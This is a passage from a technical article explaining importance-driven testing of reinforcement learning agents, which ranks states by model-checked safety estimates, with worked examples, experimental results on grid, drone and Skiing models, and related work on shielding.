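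The method needs an MDP, a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, and a safety objective. The objective consists of a property, such as not entering the lava within n steps, and a threshold δ, the lowest acceptable probability that the property holds.

### Two estimates and a rank

For each state, the method computes an optimistic estimate, the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve from there, and a pessimistic estimate, the lowest. Both estimates cover only policies that agree with the decisions the tester has already seen, which at the start means every policy.

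Probabilistic model checking computes these values by working backwards from the horizon. With no steps left, an unsafe state has the value 0 and any other state has the value 1. With n steps left, the optimistic value of taking action a in state s is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

e_opt(s, a, n) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · e_opt(s′, n − 1).

The optimistic estimate of a state is the value of its best action. The pessimistic estimate comes from the same calculation with the worst action at every step. The rank of a state is the largest gap in optimistic value between two of its actions:

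rank(s, n) = maxₐ e_opt(s, a, n) − minₐ e_opt(s, a, n).

On the lava grid with a horizon of three moves, the squares in row B have a rank of 0.9, the gap between a move north (0.9) and a move south (0). The squares in row A have a rank of 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09. The ice has a rank of 0 because the robot's moves there make no difference. So the top-ranked squares are the boundary states that the IJCAI search looks for, but the ranking covers the whole grid instead of a single route.

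The ICST tests calculated such gaps from the agent's own estimates, so a danger the agent overlooked would get low importance. Here the values come from the model, so the agent's misjudgments don't affect the initial ranking.

The idea of ranking an agent's decisions comes from *Ranking Policy Decisions* by Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021). They adapted a debugging technique that flags lines of code run more often in failed tests than in passed ones. In randomly chosen states, they replaced the agent's action with a default, such as repeating the previous action, and recorded whether the run still succeeded. A decision is important if runs tend to fail when the default replaces it.

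To check the ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept the agent's top-ranked decisions and used the default everywhere else. In the game Pong, recovering 90% of the original performance required the agent's own decisions in 21% of the states, compared with 79% under a random ranking. In Demon Attack, 20% of the states were enough, but the agent spent 98% of its steps in them, so the default rarely replaced its decisions.

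*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) instead estimated each decision's causal effect on reward, and *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2023) ranked clusters of states. These earlier rankings are statistical estimates and need no model. Pranger and colleagues calculate their ranking from the MDP, so it also covers states that no run has visited.

### The test loop

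The basic method repeats four steps:

1. Compute both estimates for every state. A state is safe if its pessimistic estimate is at least δ, and it fails if its optimistic estimate is below δ.
2. Stop if the two estimates are almost equal in every state. Otherwise, rank the states.
3. Query the policy in the highest-ranked states, which means recording the action it picks in each.
4. Delete all the other actions in those states from the MDP, and start again.

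(The paper's text also fails a state whose optimistic estimate equals δ. The printed algorithm doesn't, and it must be right, because with δ = 1 the other rule would fail every state.)

An example environment has two states, s0 and s1, and a threshold of 0.5. In s0, action a leads to s1, and action b leads to s1 or to lava with probability 0.5 each. In s1, action c is safe, and action d is safe with probability 0.2. The rank of s0 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the rank of s1 is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the tester queries s1 first.

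| What the tester knows | Estimates for s0 | Estimates for s1 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.1 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | both undecided |
| The policy picks c in s1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | both safe |
| The policy picks d in s1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | both fail |

One query settles both states. If the tester had started with s0, neither answer would have settled either state. The estimates for s0 would still range from 0.2 to 1 after answer a, and from 0.1 to 0.5 after answer b.

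The published stopping rule would still query s0, because its two estimates differ by more than 0.05, the tolerance used in the experiments. This would give a more exact probability but could not change the verdict, so a tester who wants only verdicts could stop earlier.

A bad decision also changes the ranking. Suppose the robot on the lava grid moves south from a square in row B. The optimistic estimate for that square drops to 0. Moving south from the square north of it is now fatal too, so the northern square's rank rises from 0.09 to 0.9, and the method will query it soon. In this way, the failing region grows outwards from the hazard until it reaches states where the agent's decisions keep it safe.

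Pranger and colleagues call their selection of tests optimal because the tester always checks the states most critical for safety, but the method doesn't necessarily use the fewest possible queries. If the example had a third state with a rank of 0.9 that no other state leads to, the tester would query it before s1, even though the answer would settle only that state.

### What the proof covers

The loop deletes only actions that the agent doesn't take, so the agent's policy is always among the policies still possible. Its real probability of staying safe in the model therefore lies between the two estimates. If the worst remaining policy meets the threshold, the agent does too, whatever it does in unqueried states. In the example, once the tester knows that the policy picks c in s1, s0 is safe even if the policy picks b in s0.

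The optimistic estimate also separates the agent's mistakes from unavoidable failures, which is difficult without a model. If a state fails before the first query, no policy could have met the threshold from there, while a state that fails only after some queries does so because of the agent's decisions.

The tester calculates all of this from the model. In the basic version, it doesn't run the agent in its environment, but only shows it states and records its actions. If the MDP is wrong, more queries won't reveal it. Suppose the robot skids one time in ten in the model of the lava grid, but three times in ten on the real floor. With a threshold of 0.8 and a horizon of three moves, the tester needs only one query to verify a square in row B where the robot heads north, because its chance of staying safe in the model is 0.9. Its real chance is 0.7, which is below the threshold. A few dozen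 runs on the real floor would probably expose the error.

The proof also applies only to the exact states in the model, so it doesn't cover a noisy sensor reading that makes the agent choose a different action. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) contrast step-wise with multi-step verification. Step-wise methods can prove that a network avoids an unsafe action for a range of inputs, such as all sensor readings close to a given one, but they ignore what happens afterwards. Multi-step methods follow the consequences over time, which makes them much harder to scale. Importance-driven testing also follows the consequences, but it doesn't analyse the network because it only needs to know the agent's action in each state.

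### Results on a grid and a drone

Pranger and colleagues compared their method with two others. The first uses the same loop but queries states in random order instead of ranking them. The second, random testing, runs the agent from random states and reports any violations.

They started with a slippery grid containing lava. Its 49 squares and the four directions the agent can face make 196 states. The threshold was 1, so a state failed if the agent had any chance of entering the lava from it. They tested two agents. The first had always started its training runs from the same state. The method classified all 196 states for this agent with 33 queries, finding 145 safe and 51 failing, though the paper doesn't report how many of the 51 would have failed for every possible agent. The second agent had trained from random starting states. It was safe in every state where safety was possible,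 and the method proved this in one round of at most ten queries.

Without the ranking, the loop had to query almost every state to classify the whole grid for the first agent. Random testing found only a few failing states and couldn't prove that any state was safe.

The second experiment used a model of a drone that has to reach a goal without hitting buildings or leaving the area. The model has 25,517 states, and the required probability of staying safe was 0.95. The five policies, one for each level of wind noise, came from a control method that Badings and colleagues designed for safety, rather than from reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore mainly shows how the testing method performs on a larger model.

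| Wind noise | Avoidable failing states | Time with ranking | Time without ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 s | 2,227 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

(The times come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the first pair for a noise level of about 0.25, which appears to be a mistake.) The ranking made testing almost seven times faster at the two lowest noise levels, but less than twice as fast at the highest. Strong wind may leave more states where the choice of action matters.

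With a budget of 50,000 queries and at most three steps per test, random testing produced an average of 613 failed tests at noise level 0.75 and 1,120 at level 1.0. At level 0.75, only 15 states failed because of the policy, so most of the 613 failures probably came from hopeless starting points or bad luck. A developer with only the list of failed tests couldn't tell which failures to fix.

Counting queries may overstate the benefit of the ranking. On the grid, the unranked loop spent only 0.41 seconds of its 25.6 seconds on queries, although it queried nearly every state. When queries are this fast, a tester could query every state at the start and run the model checker once, which would give the exact probability for each state. Pranger and colleagues don't compare their method with this option. The ranking should help more when queries are slow, or when the tester has to stop early and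 wants the most dangerous states covered by then.

The method can also test performance by using the highest and lowest expected reward instead of probabilities. In an appendix, Pranger and colleagues describe tests of two agents that had to drive to the Sagrada Família on a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states and one-way streets. One agent was optimal from every state, while the other made wrong turns at several crossings that kept it from arriving in time. Random testing of the faulty agent with 2,000 queries found an average of only 13 states from which a test failed.

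### What clustering costs

The largest experiment used a publicly available agent for the Atari game Skiing, in which the skier has to avoid trees and poles. The model describes the skier by position, tilt and speed, and has about 2.2 million states. Testing every highly ranked state would take too long, so Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states with a rank above 0.8 into clusters and tested 20% of each cluster.

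These tests are actual runs of the agent. If one violates safety, every state in the cluster is marked as failing, including the untested ones. If none does, every state in the cluster is marked as passing. The next round treats these results as facts about the model.

Clustering the states reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, with an average cluster size of 25. Total running time fell by only about a third, from 127 to 86 minutes, because the model checking still had to cover the full model. Larger clusters were less efficient because one failure led the method to mark more harmless states as unsafe, and it then had to do more testing around these overestimated unsafe regions. The agent avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

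With clustering, the tests no longer prove that the agent is safe. In a cluster of 25 states, the tester tries only five. If one of the 25 is unsafe, the tests will miss it 80% of the time, and if five are unsafe, they will miss all five 29% of the time. The whole cluster then counts as safe, and so may other states that lead into it. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can miss unsafe behaviour. They expect it to work well if the agent acts alike in similar situations, but testers particularly need to find the situations where it suddenly behaves differently.

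### Random policies and learned models

Even without clustering, the proof requires a deterministic policy, because the tester has to learn everything the agent might do in a state from one query. Suppose the agent in the two-state example picks c nine times in ten and d otherwise. Its probability of staying safe from s1 is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. A tester who sees it pick c once and deletes d would calculate a probability of 1. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to policies that choose at random, which means changing how the loop restricts the MDP.

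Like shields, the method needs a model, and this requirement is harder to remove. Pranger and colleagues want to use learned models, including models of environments with continuous states and actions, and to learn the MDP while the agent trains.

Tappler and Lorber used a learned MDP to select tests for an agent playing Super Mario Bros., and found that careful selection exposed more failures. A rough model can be good enough for finding failures because running the agent confirms each one, whereas a proof depends on every probability in the model that affects safety.

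Models such as those in the ICST paper give a single estimate for each probability, with no margin of error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which shields computed from such estimates violated safety in the true environment. A pessimistic estimate calculated from such a model could be too high for the same reason.

One remedy is to learn a range for each probability, as Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do for shields in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, their cautious shield blocks it. As the agent gathers data, the ranges narrow and the shield can allow more actions.

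Importance-driven testing could use such ranges too. The pessimistic estimate would then assume the worst about both the uncertain probabilities and the agent's unknown decisions. The result would hold with high confidence instead of certainty. It would still depend on knowing which transitions are possible, as Brorholt and colleagues assume, so it would not account for hazards missing from the model.

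### Later work by the same researchers

The most recent publications that TU Graz lists for Könighofer, from 2025 and 2026, don't include an extension of importance-driven testing. The closest later work, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, including Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), is about explaining shields. It also uses model checking to calculate the risk of every action. It defines a state as critical if some of its actions are acceptably safe and others are not, so these are again states where the decision matters.

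Rieder and colleagues build small decision trees that show people why a state is critical and which actions the shield allows, rather than testing an agent in those states. For a three-lane highway, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries, while the tree that sorts states by risk has 57 nodes. The researchers plan to concentrate on the states that a trained agent visits most often.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), which Tappler co-wrote, continues his work on finding weak decisions. Its method uses learned rules to guide the agent while it acts. If following a rule raises the average reward, the policy was probably choosing badly in the situations the rule covers. In one version of Pac-Man, the rules raised the average reward from about 1,591 to 2,014, while further training left it at 1,552.
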